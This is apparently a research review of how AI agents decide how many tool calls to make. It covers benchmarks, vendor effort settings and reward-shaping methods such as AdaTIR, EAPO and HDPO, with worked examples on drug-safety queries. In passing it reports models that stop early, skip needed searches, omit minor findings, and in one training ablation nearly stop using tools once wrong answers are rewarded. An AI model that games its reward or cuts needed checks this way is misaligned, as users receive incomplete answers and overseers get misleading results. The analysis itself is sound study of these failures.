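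This rate measures the share of a model's calls that were useful, but it doesn't measure coverage. A model that made one useful call and stopped would have a rate of 100% if the grader accepted its answer. TAE-Bench prevents this by giving no credit for incomplete results, so an audit of 32 receipts has to be right about all of them. Liu and colleagues deliberately don't score a model by the share of the graph it obtained, because a valid solution may skip some items. For example, a model that computes a sum directly doesn't need subtotals.

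Across all 191 tasks, each of the 27 models tested made more calls on average in its failed runs than in its successful ones. Models with the same success rate could differ greatly in how many calls they made. Of the 43 tasks that require a model to work out its own strategy, GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28, but Astra averaged 26.2 calls and Kimi 62.4.

Liu and colleagues then compared models from the same developer on tasks that both had solved. In 19 of 22 pairs, the more accurate model made fewer calls. On 102 shared tasks, for example, MiMo-V2.6-Pro averaged 28.5 calls and the smaller MiMo-V2.6-Flash averaged 33.1. Most of the difference came from calls that ran successfully but produced no new evidence, of which Pro made about 3.8 fewer per task. Pro made nearly as many effective calls as Flash (14.8 against 15.2). The pairs overlap and the models differ in many ways, so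 these results don't show that training a given model to make fewer calls would have the same effect.

The receipt audit also shows why the number of calls is a poor measure of breadth. GPT-6.1 Sol combined the 32 receipts into four sheets and finished in 14 calls. GPT-6.1 Terra read each receipt with a separate call and made 50 calls, while DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made 85. All three covered every receipt and passed the audit.

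### Finding every tool a task needs

A model can't consult a source without the tool for it. Arcade, a company that connects AI agents to business software, has about 8,200 tools in its catalogue, too many for a model to read all their descriptions at once. The agent instead describes its task, and Arcade's system returns the five tools that match best. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) evaluate this system, which their own company sells.

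Completeness is a strict measure of tool search. It is the share of requests for which every needed tool appears in the top ten results. If an agent has to find a record and then edit it, but the search returns only the editing tool, recall is 50% but completeness is zero, because the agent can't do the task. On a public benchmark of 7,961 requests and 44,453 tools, Arcade's system achieved 45.2% completeness, against 28.8% for a standard keyword search. Its recall was 55.2%, which overstates how often an agent would get every tool it needs.

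In tests on realistic office tasks, with a smaller catalogue of 100 tools, the agent's first request returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions. Partee and colleagues attribute only one of the 24 tools missing from the other sessions to the search system's ranking. Most of the rest were missing because the agent left out a part of the task when splitting it up, so it never asked for the tool. In the drug example, an agent that asks for tools to check "dosage" and "interactions" may never learn that a database of side-effect reports exists. Removing a penalty on later tool calls would not correct this error, because the penalty would not be its cause.

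Poor planning also hurts agents that have all their tools from the start. *PaperArena* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 784 questions about scientific papers, many of which require combining several papers. The best agent, built on the 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.8% correctly, while doctoral-level experts correctly answered 83.5% of a 200-question subset. When Gemini worked alone, it ran code more than five times as often as the shortest workable plan required and searched the web more than twice as often, so the agents did not fail by making too few calls overall. Giving a single agent the shortest plan in advance made it more accurate than a team of agents planning for themselves. On these questions, choosing the right tools mattered more than using tools more often.

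### What biomedical agents report

None of the biomedical projects described here reports finding that a model tuned to make few calls was missing sources, retraining it to consult them all, and measuring the difference. That comparison would be the most direct evidence of harm. Three of the projects touch on parts of the problem.

*BioTool* (2026) provides training data for calling biomedical databases. It criticises earlier agents for covering only a limited set of tools and lacking a full interface to the main databases. Those agents missed sources they weren't connected to, which is a different problem from being rewarded for making few calls.

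*Mozi* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a drug-discovery system, comes closer because it is designed to be economical. A supervising model writes a plan of "minimal necessary steps" and stops early once it judges the information sufficient. For established procedures, however, the system uses fixed workflows. The one for choosing a drug target always gathers evidence from both the literature and clinical trials, so the model can't skip either. On a benchmark of drug-discovery tasks, Mozi answered 33 of 54 classification questions correctly, against 20 for an earlier agent running on the same model. Those scores don't show whether the short plans left out useful sources.

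The clearest sign of underuse comes from *OpenBioRQ*, in which Jeong (2026) gave models access to ten biomedical tools and asked them unsolved research questions. On a harder group of questions, GLM-5.1 made no tool call 65% of the time and DeepSeek-V4 62% of the time, either declining to answer or answering from memory. Qwen3.6 made no tool call on only 22% of the same questions, so the questions alone don't explain the behaviour. Nothing in the results links it to a penalty on tool calls either.

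Skipping these calls may not have hurt the answers much. Jeong graded each answer against a checklist and counted a question as solved if its answer earned at least half the credit. On the 657 hardest questions, GLM-5.1 solved 26.6% with tools and 30.8% without them, and Jeong concludes that tools gave no measurable advantage. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5.5, which solved 66.7% of the same questions with tools and 60.8% without, a gap that is probably not due to chance. The pass mark also leaves out some of the benefit of consulting more sources, because an answer that improves from 60% to 90% of the checklist counts as solved either way.

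### When more calls go with worse answers

Some evidence seems to favour a moderate number of calls even on broad medical tasks. *CAREAgent*, by Hou, Huai and colleagues (2026), is a 7-billion-parameter model that reads a patient's record and writes a set of clinical orders, such as drugs, tests and nursing care. It can search 250 medical documents and run clinical calculators. The researchers compared its orders with reference orders and grouped the results by how many tool calls the model made.

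| Tool calls | MedChain, recall (%) | F1 (%) | ClinicalBench, recall (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 42.2 | 28.2 | 30.3 | 26.8 |
| 2–3 | 47.5 | 30.4 | 35.6 | 28.3 |
| 4–9 | 9.0 | 5.3 | 10.3 | 8.9 |

Two or three calls did best on both sets of patient cases, and four or more did far worse. Hou and colleagues suggest that too many calls bring in redundant or noisy information and disrupt the model's reasoning. But the model chose how many calls to make, and it may have made more of them for patients whose cases were harder. Extra calls could then help and still go with lower scores, as in this invented example:

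| Tool calls | Easy cases | Hard cases | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–3 | 90 cases, F1 of 35% | 10 cases, F1 of 5% | 32% |
| 4–9 | None | 40 cases, F1 of 10% | 10% |

In the hard cases, making more calls doubles the score from 5% to 10%. But when all cases are averaged, making more calls appears to cut the score by two-thirds, because all the easy cases are in the first row. The same problem affects the finding from TAE-Bench that failed runs contain more calls.

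Broken runs are another possible explanation. CAREAgent's recall on MedChain was 9.0% with four or more calls, compared with 42.2% with one call or none. This drop seems too large to come from noisy search results alone, and it suggests that many of these runs never produced a usable set of orders. Cao and colleagues found that their own agent tended to get stuck repeating failed calls. If CAREAgent did the same, the failures led to the high call counts rather than resulting from them.

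The table also conflicts with CAREAgent's main results, where its overall F1 score was 31.8% on MedChain and 31.9% on ClinicalBench. Both scores are higher than those of any of the three groups on either benchmark. An overall average can't exceed the averages of all its parts, so the breakdown must come from different runs or a different calculation.

In a separate experiment by Hou and colleagues, removing the tools lowered recall from 51.7% to 30.0% on MedChain and from 40.0% to 12.9% on ClinicalBench, so the orders were much more complete with tools. To find out whether a fourth or fifth call helps, researchers would need to run the same patients' cases under different call limits.

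## What model makers report about tool use in released models

The leading released models have settings that change how much work they do, so developers who build on them can run the same cases with more or fewer tool calls. Their makers publish guides that explain these settings and describe how readily each model calls tools. The guides make comparisons in words such as "less often" and give no call counts, so they show the direction of a change but not its size.

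### Effort settings in the newest models

The main control for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 is a setting called effort, with five levels from low to max. According to Anthropic's *Effort*, the setting affects every token the model writes, including its reasoning, answer and tool requests, and lower effort means "fewer and terser tool calls". Anthropic's *What does Claude's effort setting control*, written for ordinary users, explains that at higher effort Claude thinks longer, makes more tool calls and checks more of its work.

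The setting defaults to high for Fable 5.2, Opus 5 and earlier Opus models, but to medium for Opus 5.5. A developer who switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 without choosing a level therefore moves from high to medium and may get fewer tool calls. This isn't certain, because the same level name can stand for different amounts of thinking in different models, according to Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1*.

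Anthropic's clearest warning about underuse in a current model is that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small, fast model, is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, when it runs at low effort with a long agent prompt. Anthropic recommends low effort for chat and short tool tasks, and high effort for knowledge work and longer agent tasks. For Fable 5.2, it advises starting at high effort and lowering it only where the developer's own tests show that quality holds. Those tests need to measure coverage, or quality may appear to hold after the model has stopped consulting some of its sources.

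OpenAI's newest guidance, *Using GPT-6.2*, focuses more on unfinished work than on searching. It recommends medium reasoning effort for new applications of GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol. When a user's intent is unclear, Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation. The guide offers sample instructions telling the model to account for every part of the request and to check, before finishing, whether anything still needs verification. It adds that higher effort can help the model persist through those checks. The guide does not compare how often Astra and earlier models call tools.

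Google's *What's new in Gemini 3.5 Flash* describes a similar control for the Gemini 3 series. Google lowered the default level from high to medium for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and recommends high for the most difficult tasks because it allows longer reasoning and more function (tool) calls. To reduce unnecessary calls, Google suggests lowering the level or changing the system instructions, which are the standing instructions a developer gives a model. But the level applies to all of the model's work on a request, so lowering it may also remove calls that the task needed.

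Raising effort risks overuse instead. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* warns that higher effort can lead to unnecessary searching, and even make the output worse, if the instructions conflict, the stopping criteria are weak or the model has open-ended access to tools. Effort therefore moves a model between underuse and overuse but doesn't help it identify which calls matter.

Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* advises developers to pick a more capable model if Claude had all the relevant context, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong, but to raise the effort level if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests. This is close to the distinction between failing to extract facts and failing to look for them.

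### Changes from one release to the next

OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* describes GPT-5, released in August 2025, as thorough by default when it gathers context. Instructions that had suited other models, such as "Be THOROUGH when gathering information", could lead it to make too many tool calls. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025) warned of the opposite problem. GPT-5.1 could be so concise that its answers were incomplete, and it could end long tasks early, so OpenAI advised developers to stress persistence and completeness.

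OpenAI also reports that GPT-5 sometimes stopped too early in its "minimal" reasoning mode. The same model could gather too much information or stop too soon depending on how developers ran it, so comparisons between releases can mislead unless the settings match.

Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 explores more at the start of a task than earlier models did. Developers had written instructions such as "If in doubt, use [tool]" for models that called tools too rarely, and these led Opus 4.6 to make needless calls. Anthropic advises replacing them with instructions to use a tool under specific conditions, such as when it would improve the model's understanding of the problem.

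According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (April 2026), the next release, Opus 4.7, calls tools less often than Opus 4.6 and reasons more, which "produces better results in many cases". Anthropic advises users who want more searching or file reading to explain when and why the model should use the tool. Opus 4.7 also hands less work to subagents, extra copies of a model that each take part of a task. That could matter for broad tasks, since Anthropic suggests subagents for work spread across many files or independent items.

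Fewer calls may have given worse results outside the "many cases" Anthropic mentions, but Anthropic doesn't identify those cases. The post is also about programming, where a failed test can show that the model should have read another file. A survey of medical databases has no such test unless someone writes one.

Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 4.8* says that this version still tends to favour reasoning over tool calls, which gives better results in most cases. It recommends high or extra-high effort for substantially more tool use in searching and coding. By contrast, Anthropic describes Claude Sonnet 5 as readier to use tools than Sonnet 4.6, though less so when users turn its thinking off. At low effort, Claude Fable 5.1 is less likely than Fable 5 to search and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic lists this among the topics of its Fable 5.1 guide but not among those of its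 Fable 5.2 guide. It may have fixed the problem, or it may have left the topic out in favour of more pressing ones.

None of these documents describes the rewards used in training, so we can't tell from them whether a penalty on tool calls caused any of the changes. Opus 4.7 best fits that explanation, because a penalty could well make a model reason more and call tools less. But a model that had become better at reasoning might also need fewer calls, and Ross and colleagues found that the balance of training examples alone can change how readily a model calls tools. Lower default effort is an unlikely explanation, because Anthropic raised the default in Claude Code, its programming tool, with the same release.

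The change in Fable 5.1 appears at low effort, which reduces all of a model's output. Its searches could have declined because it used fewer tokens overall, without a penalty on tool calls. The reversals between releases don't rule out a penalty, however, since a developer can strengthen it for one model and weaken it for the next.

### Budgets, required searches and stopping rules

Developers can also limit a model's work more directly with a token cap. Anthropic's max_tokens parameter limits the reasoning and response text in one request, and the response stops at the limit even if it is unfinished. By contrast, Anthropic calls effort a behavioural signal, which guides how much work the model does without guaranteeing a specific amount. A token cap doesn't directly limit the number of tool calls in a task, because when the developer's application runs the tools, it sends each set of results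 back in a new request, and the cap applies separately to each request.

OpenAI recommended limiting GPT-5's searches with a "tool budget", along with instructions on when to be more or less thorough. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 guide has a more flexible version called a retrieval budget. For ordinary questions, the model should start with one broad search and answer if the top results contain enough evidence to cite. It should search again only under listed conditions, such as when a required fact is missing, the user asked for exhaustive coverage, or the answer would otherwise contain an important unsupported claim. It should not search again just to improve the wording or add examples.

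This instruction is more selective than telling a model to use tools sparingly, which cut necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones in tests on open models. But the model may not always follow it, and OpenAI gives no figures on how well GPT-5.5 does. A developer who needs a firm limit can set the application to block further calls.

Other instructions set a minimum level of tool use. Fable 5.1 tends to answer from memory, so Anthropic suggests raising the effort level for the affected turns or adding an instruction to search first. The sample instruction covers questions that are mainly about a name the model doesn't confidently recognise, or a name from a field that changes within months. The model should search for the name exactly as the user wrote it, even if it has some background knowledge, because partial knowledge can make an outdated answer sound authoritative.

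Anthropic has a stricter rule for children's doses of over-the-counter medicines. The wording varies by Claude model, but in every version, if Claude has web search, it searches for the product's label and then searches again to confirm it against an official copy. Without the label, Claude gives no dose from memory and refers the person elsewhere, such as to a pharmacist or the child's doctor. Anthropic acknowledges that the searches add delay and cost. The rule protects against a wrong dose, but it doesn't make the answer broader, because both searches concern the same label. A model could follow the rule perfectly without ever looking for interactions with the child's other medicines.

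Persistence instructions address a different failure, in which the model stops before finishing work it has already identified. Anthropic's sample instruction for Fable 5.1 is to check the last paragraph before stopping and, if it contains a plan or a promise, to do that work immediately, including gathering any missing information. For GPT-5.1, OpenAI suggests a planning tool in which the model lists its steps. The model must complete each step, or explicitly cancel it with a reason, before it finishes.

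Such a list could help with broad tasks if the developer requires an entry for each source. If the model writes the list itself, it can complete every step and still miss a database it left off the list. The developer's wording also matters because Opus 4.8 interprets instructions literally. Anthropic says that it does not silently extend an instruction from one item to another, so if it is told to check one of the patient's drugs for interactions, it might not check the rest.

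A prompt can make an answer less complete without reducing the number of tool calls. Anthropic found this when developers used Opus 4.8 to review code with prompts written for older models, such as "only report high-severity issues". The model might investigate just as thoroughly and find the same bugs, but leave out those it judged too minor. More tool calls would not help, because the model would already have found the bugs. Anthropic recommends asking it to report every finding with a confidence level and a severity, then filtering the list in a later step.

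### The same instruction on two questions

The GPT-5.5 guide includes a stopping rule that works well for simple lookups. After each tool result, the model checks whether it can answer the user's core request with useful evidence and citations, and answers if it can.

Suppose a developer adds this rule to the drug-safety assistant. A pharmacist asks which tablet strengths the drug comes in. The product labels contain the answer, so the model makes one call and stops, as it should. Then the doctor asks about the 74-year-old patient. The labels' advice to halve the dose gives the model a direct answer and a source to cite, so it stops again and misses the interaction with the blood thinner and the bleeds in older patients.

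OpenAI's safeguards might not prevent this. The same guide instructs the model to put correctness ahead of making fewer calls, but the model has no evidence that "yes, at half the usual dose" is wrong. The retrieval budget allows more searches when a user asks for exhaustive coverage, but the doctor asked a yes-or-no question. It also allows more searches when a required fact is missing, but no instruction lists interactions and side-effect reports as required. These exceptions work best for someone who already knows what a complete answer should contain.

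The table shows what would happen if the model followed three different instructions exactly. Coverage uses the invented shares from earlier.

| Instruction | Tablet strengths | Safety for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Stop once you can answer the core question | 1 call, complete | 1 call, 40% coverage |
| Always query all five databases | 5 calls, 4 of them needless | 5 calls, 100% coverage |
| Query all five if the question is about safety for a patient; otherwise stop once you can answer | 1 call, complete | 5 calls, 100% coverage |

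The second instruction corrects the doctor's answer by making the pharmacist wait. The third follows OpenAI's general advice to use decision rules rather than absolute rules for judgments such as when to search. The suggested prompt in the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* has a "Stop rules" section for this kind of rule.

The third instruction works only if the model classifies the question correctly. A model could misclassify "Can the patient take ibuprofen with it?" as a quick lookup about two drugs. The answer also depends on the patient, because ibuprofen can harm weak kidneys and makes bleeding more likely in someone on a blood thinner.

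## Training experiments that penalise only unnecessary calls

An instruction to query five databases whenever a patient's safety is at stake works only if the developer already knows which questions need all five. Training with a selective penalty instead uses the model's own attempts to estimate which questions need more calls. If the model usually answers a question correctly, or sometimes does so with fewer calls, training treats the extra calls as unnecessary and lowers the reward for them. If the model usually fails, the penalty shrinks or disappears.

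### AdaTIR: penalties on easy tasks only

*AdaTIR* (January 2026) defines a task's difficulty as the share of its rollouts that fail. When the difficulty is below 0.8, each correct rollout receives a negative efficiency reward:

efficiency reward = −λ × sin(π/2 × calls ÷ maximum calls)

Wrong rollouts and all rollouts on harder tasks get an efficiency reward of zero. The main experiments allow at most four calls, so the sine is 0.38 for one call, 0.71 for two, 0.92 for three and 1 for four. The first call therefore lowers the reward the most.

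AdaTIR standardises correctness and efficiency separately within the group. A correct rollout's final advantage is then

advantage = A + 0.9 × E

where A is its advantage from correctness and E is its advantage from efficiency. A clip keeps the size of E at or below 0.99 × |A| + 0.0001.

The clip is meant to prevent sign reversal, in which a correct rollout gets a negative advantage. It does so in any group with at least one wrong answer, because a correct rollout always keeps at least 11% of A. If every rollout is correct, A is zero and the efficiency term is at most 0.00009 in size. A correct rollout's advantage can still be negative, but it is tiny compared with the −1.30 that OTC's reward gave the four-call rollout in the drug-safety example. AdaTIR's penalty is therefore almost zero on tasks the model always solves. Most of the pressure to make fewer calls must come from tasks it sometimes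 fails, which fits poorly with the paper's description of efficiency as a guide once the model has mastered a task.

The threshold of 0.8 also defines easy tasks broadly, including any that the model solves in more than one rollout in five, which means at least four in a group of 16. The table gives the advantages just above and just below the threshold when one correct rollout makes no calls and the others make two.

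| Rollout | 3 of 16 correct | 4 of 16 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, no calls | +2.08 | +2.16 |
| Correct, two calls | +2.08 | +0.19 |
| Wrong | −0.48 | −0.58 |

One more success cuts the advantage of a correct two-call rollout by 91%, even though the model still fails the task three times out of four. If the rollout without calls was a lucky guess, training reinforces the guess 11 times as strongly as the calls that worked. The advantage of the correct two-call rollout is small partly because wrong rollouts get the same efficiency reward as a rollout with no calls. This raises the group's average, so correct rollouts look wasteful by comparison. Even if all four correct rollouts made the same two calls, each would get only +0.19. These advantages are calculated from the published formulas, not measured.

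The measured results are better than this might suggest. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models to solve maths problems with a Python interpreter and compared them with the same models trained by ordinary GRPO. GSM8K is a set of school word problems, and the AMC is the qualifying competition for the AIME.

| Test | 3B, accuracy (%) | Calls | 7B, accuracy (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5 → 87.1 | 1.19 → 0.22 | 91.0 → 92.8 | 0.83 → 0.02 |
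| AMC 2023 | 60.2 → 58.0 | 2.02 → 1.35 | 74.7 → 72.3 | 1.44 → 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 26.3 → 29.2 | 2.52 → 1.63 | 33.8 → 37.1 | 2.02 → 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.2 → 23.8 | 2.58 → 2.01 | 27.1 → 27.3 | 2.01 → 1.57 |

The 7B model nearly stopped calling the interpreter on GSM8K but kept about three-quarters of its calls on the AIME, so it learned to distinguish easy problems from hard ones. Its gain on the 2024 AIME is one more problem out of 30. The AMC is the only test on which both models became less accurate, by a little over 2 points each. The threshold would usually class problems of this medium difficulty as easy, even though the model fails many of them. However, the drop is small enough to be chance.

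To test clipping, the researchers trained a 1.5B model with the difficulty rule but without clipping. It solved 15 of the 60 AIME problems from the two years, compared with 16 for ordinary GRPO and 18 for the full method. These differences are too small to prove much, but training without clipping also became unstable and collapsed after about 1,100 steps, which is stronger evidence that clipping helps.

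A smaller experiment used search instead of code. Average accuracy over seven sets of factual questions rose from 30.0% to 31.3%, while searches fell from 1.00 to 0.95 per question. Accuracy on one set, 2Wiki, fell slightly from 26.7% to 26.0%, although the paper describes the gain as consistent across all seven. Both versions made about one search per 2Wiki question, even though each question needs at least two facts. Penalising only unnecessary calls can avoid discouraging useful ones, but it doesn't encourage a model to make useful calls that it was already missing.

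### EAPO: rollouts that must work without tools

AdaTIR measures success with tools available, so a task that the model always solves by looking something up counts as easy, even if the model could never answer it from memory. Efficient Agentic Policy Optimization (EAPO), which Chen and colleagues introduced in *Learning When Not to Act* (June 2026), also measures success without tools. In every group of 16 rollouts, at least two are tool-free. In these, the prompt forbids calls, and the training software blocks any that the model attempts.

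EAPO multiplies each rollout's original reward by

d + (1 − d) × e

Here d is the share of rollouts that failed. The term e is 1 for a rollout that makes no more calls than the correct rollout with the fewest calls, and it is divided by about 2.7 for each extra call. The table shows worked examples for an easier task and a harder one.

| Extra calls | e | Multiplier, 12 of 16 correct (d = 0.25) | Multiplier, 2 of 16 correct (d = 0.875) |
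|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.88 |

A correct answer can lose at most 12.5% of its reward on the harder question and up to 75% on the easier one. The penalty changes gradually with difficulty, rather than in a sudden step as in AdaTIR.

But EAPO has no clip, so sign reversal can happen again. Suppose six of the 12 correct rollouts make no extra calls and six make two. If EAPO standardises rewards as GRPO does, the six with extra calls get an advantage of −0.38. On the harder task, with one correct rollout of each kind, the one without extra calls gets +2.81 and the other gets +2.47, so training strongly encourages both.

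The forced rollouts help most when the model needs the tool, because they then fail, which keeps d at 0.125 or higher and stops the minimum number of calls from falling to zero. But if either of the two rollouts succeeds by guessing, the minimum drops to zero and every call counts as extra. The chance of at least one success is 19% if a guess is right one time in ten, and 75% for a yes-or-no question.

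Chen and colleagues gave their models a search engine and a Python interpreter. The table compares EAPO with ordinary GRPO. The scores are accuracy for maths and F1 for questions that link several facts. F1 here measures the word overlap between the answer and the reference answer.

| Model and task | Score (%) | Calls |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, maths | 51.7 → 55.0 | 1.13 → 0.97 |
| 3B, linked facts | 36.3 → 42.9 | 2.54 → 2.01 |
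| 7B, maths | 60.2 → 63.5 | 0.96 → 0.99 |
| 7B, linked facts | 46.8 → 51.6 | 2.87 → 2.08 |

The 7B model's score across nine benchmarks rose from 54.2 to 58.2 points, a relative improvement of 7.27%, while it made 18.33% fewer tool calls. The entire reduction came from search. On 2Wiki, searches fell from 2.95 to 1.71 per question while F1 rose from 45.0% to 58.6%, so many of the searches it dropped were probably harmful.

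EAPO left unnecessary tool calls in place on the easiest problems. After training, the 7B model still called a tool 1.01 times per GSM8K problem and scored 92.0%. The same model scored 90.2% without tools before any training, and AdaTIR reduced its calls to 0.02 per problem. EAPO may have had less effect possibly because its tool-free rollouts use a prompt that forbids tools. The model may learn to solve problems without tools under that prompt but transfer little of this to the normal prompt.

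The comparison also lacks the most relevant baselines, because Chen and colleagues did not train a model with OTC or any other penalty on calls. Their results show that EAPO beats several methods built mainly to improve accuracy, but not whether a selective penalty beats a uniform one. They also did not remove the forced rollouts alone to measure what those contribute.

When EAPO's reward adjustment was removed, searches on HotpotQA rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and F1 fell from 54.1% to 51.2%, so the penalty seems to have helped. EAPO also gives extra weight to the words a model was least sure of in correct rollouts and most sure of in wrong ones. Without that weighting, the model searched only 1.48 times per question and F1 fell to 51.4%.

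### HDPO: separate channels for accuracy and efficiency

*Act Wisely* (Yan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) starts from a problem with adding a call penalty to the accuracy reward. A strong penalty suppresses calls that hard tasks need, while a mild one has almost no effect because GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, which comes mostly from differences in correctness.

The second half of this argument holds only for groups that mix right and wrong answers. Xu and colleagues prove the opposite for groups in which every answer is correct, where even a tiny penalty acts at full strength. Yan and colleagues trained on questions that the model answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, so most of their groups would have been mixed, at least early in training.

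Hierarchical Decoupled Policy Optimization (HDPO) gives each rollout two rewards. The accuracy reward is 0.9 for a correct answer plus 0.1 for the right format. The efficiency reward is 1 ÷ (calls + 1) if the answer is correct, and 0 otherwise. HDPO calculates the accuracy advantage across all 16 rollouts, but it compares efficiency only among the correct ones and ignores efficiency if fewer than two are correct. The training loss combines the two, with weights of 1 for accuracy and 0.15 for efficiency.

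This design applies the weight of 0.15 after the standardising step, so GRPO can't cancel it, and lowering it weakens the penalty. The efficiency comparison also excludes wrong rollouts, so they can't make a correct rollout look wasteful the way they do in AdaTIR.

Yan and colleagues used HDPO to train Metis, an 8-billion-parameter model that answers questions about images and can run code or search for text and images. The abstract reports that Metis cut tool use by orders of magnitude, "e.g., from 98% to 2%". According to the introduction, 98% is the rate for a model trained with standard GRPO and 2% is the rate for Metis, so the figures compare two trained models, not one model before and after training. The introduction also describes the calls as "redundant", but a rate of tool use doesn't measure how many calls were redundant. The paper doesn't name a benchmark for these figures, and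 elsewhere puts the reduction at "over 90%".

Neither the table comparing penalty weights nor the project page for *Act Wisely* gives call counts for each benchmark. The 2% figure is very unlikely to apply to every benchmark, since Yan and colleagues credit running code for a large gain on one of their maths tests. It is best read as the most striking case rather than an average.

The accuracy results are better documented. V* and HRBench test fine detail in images, CharXiv uses scientific charts, and MathVista combines maths with pictures.

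| Weight on efficiency | V* (%) | HRBench 8K (%) | CharXiv reasoning (%) | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard GRPO) | 88.7 | 79.2 | 51.0 | 76.9 |
| 0.10 | 88.0 | 81.0 | 52.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.15 | 91.1 | 82.0 | 54.1 | 78.0 |
| 0.20 | 87.4 | 80.5 | 51.5 | 77.2 |

A weight of 0.15 gave the best score on every test. At 0.20, accuracy dropped on all four tests, and on V* it was lower than with no penalty. Yan and colleagues attribute the drop to the loss of useful calls, which is plausible but hard to confirm without the number of calls. They also criticise combined rewards for being sensitive to the choice of weight, yet here changing the weight by 0.05 could raise or lower the V* score by more than 3 points. The table has no results for the same model trained with a combined reward, so the experiment supports adding an efficiency reward but not the central claim that it works because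 it is kept separate.

### Other ways to identify an unnecessary call

Four further methods differ mainly in how they decide which calls a question needed.

Lan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *LightSearcher*, record the fewest searches that have produced a correct answer to each question during training, and reduce the reward for any beyond that number. They also keep a written memory of lessons drawn from good and bad rollouts, and add it to the training prompt along with an example of a successful rollout. Their experiments with a 7B model on HotpotQA separate the penalty from these aids:

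| | No penalty, F1 (%) | Searches | Penalty, F1 (%) | Searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory or example | 51.3 | 2.16 | 49.3 | 1.03 |
| Memory and example | 54.5 | 2.06 | 54.1 | 1.62 |

On its own, the penalty halved the number of searches and lowered F1 by 2 points, even though it applied only to correct answers. With the memory and example in the prompt, it lowered F1 by only 0.4 points. When Lan and colleagues removed only the memory, they described the model as "overly conservative" because it failed to look up information it needed. Results on MuSiQue, the hardest of their test sets, also hint at underuse. The full model searched slightly less on questions it got wrong than on those it got right (1.26 times against 1.34), whereas on the other three sets it searched more on questions it got wrong.

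Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SlimSearcher*, tested a selective penalty on much longer tasks. A wrong answer earns zero reward. The reward for a correct answer falls as the number of tool calls rises relative to the fewest made by any correct rollout in its group. If the fewest is ten, a rollout with twelve calls keeps 90% of its reward, and one with twenty keeps 54%. A second factor penalises text length in the same way. On GAIA, a 30-billion-parameter research model went from 20.6 rounds of tool calls to 10.6, while its accuracy rose from 68.2% to 70.9%.

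That comparison includes the effect of additional training. For a second 30B model, the researchers also ran the same training without the efficiency terms. Compared with that run, the terms cut rounds by 21% to 37% on four benchmarks. Accuracy rose by 5.8 points on GAIA and fell by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on the other three. When the researchers instead let wrong answers earn the efficiency reward, the model almost stopped using tools, as expected when wrong answers can be rewarded. It averaged 0.07 rounds on GAIA and answered 13.6% of the questions correctly.

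SlimSearcher's formula divides by the smallest number of calls made in any correct rollout. If one rollout guesses the right answer without any calls, the divisor is practically zero, and every correct rollout that made a call gets about as little reward as a wrong one. This flaw would seldom show up on these long tasks.

In *AutoSearch* (Sun, Chong and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a provisional answer after every search. Once a provisional answer matches the reference, the searches so far count as sufficient, and each later search in that rollout generally incurs a penalty of 0.1. If no provisional answer is right, every search earns a bonus of 0.025, which directly encourages the model to keep searching when it hasn't yet succeeded. In a 3B model, the efficiency reward cut searches from 3.28 to 1.36 per question, and average accuracy rose from 43.3% to 44.3%.

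In *CRISP*, Mo, Yan and colleagues (2026) judge calls by the evidence they supplied. A large model works backwards through a finished rollout and marks each step that provided evidence for the final answer, or led to a later step that did. A smaller model learns to reproduce these labels. Training then gives correct rollouts a bonus that grows with the share of useful steps. Unlike Chen and colleagues, Mo and colleagues compared their method with OTC from the same starting model.

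| Training | BrowseComp, accuracy (%) | Turns | HLE-Verified, accuracy (%) | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 36.2 | 31.0 | 33.0 | 9.9 |
| OTC | 29.4 | 21.2 | 31.9 | 4.6 |
| CRISP | 35.7 | 26.3 | 33.4 | 6.6 |

On BrowseComp, OTC, which penalises every call alike, lost 0.70 points of accuracy for each turn it saved, while CRISP, which penalises only unnecessary calls, lost 0.11. This is some of the best evidence that a selective penalty does less damage, but it is not conclusive. At most about 260 BrowseComp questions were left for testing after training, so the sampling error on each score is around 3 points. CRISP also saved fewer turns, and a milder version of OTC might have lost less accuracy.

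### Broad tasks that look easy

All seven methods use the final answer to infer which calls were necessary. This inference fails on a broad task with a lenient grader. For example, the grader marks all four of the earlier drug-safety rollouts correct. The table gives their advantages under five rewards, leaving out EAPO's forced rollouts and SlimSearcher's length term.

| Databases queried | OTC | EAPO | SlimSearcher | HDPO | AdaTIR |
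|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.97 | +1.00 | +0.99 | +0.15 | +0.00009 |
| 3 | −0.64 | −0.90 | −0.82 | −0.12 | −0.00009 |
| 4 | −1.30 | −1.09 | −1.16 | −0.18 | −0.00009 |

EAPO and SlimSearcher discourage the thorough rollouts about as strongly as OTC does. EAPO's allowance for difficulty doesn't help, because a question the model always gets right has a difficulty of zero. HDPO also discourages the thorough rollouts, but less strongly.

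AdaTIR's clip gives real protection here only when every rollout is correct. Suppose 15 of 16 rollouts are correct, eight after one query and seven after four. The four-query rollouts get an advantage of +0.03, and the one-query rollouts get +0.49. Both are positive, but training reinforces the one-query rollouts 17 times as strongly, so they will tend to replace the four-query ones.

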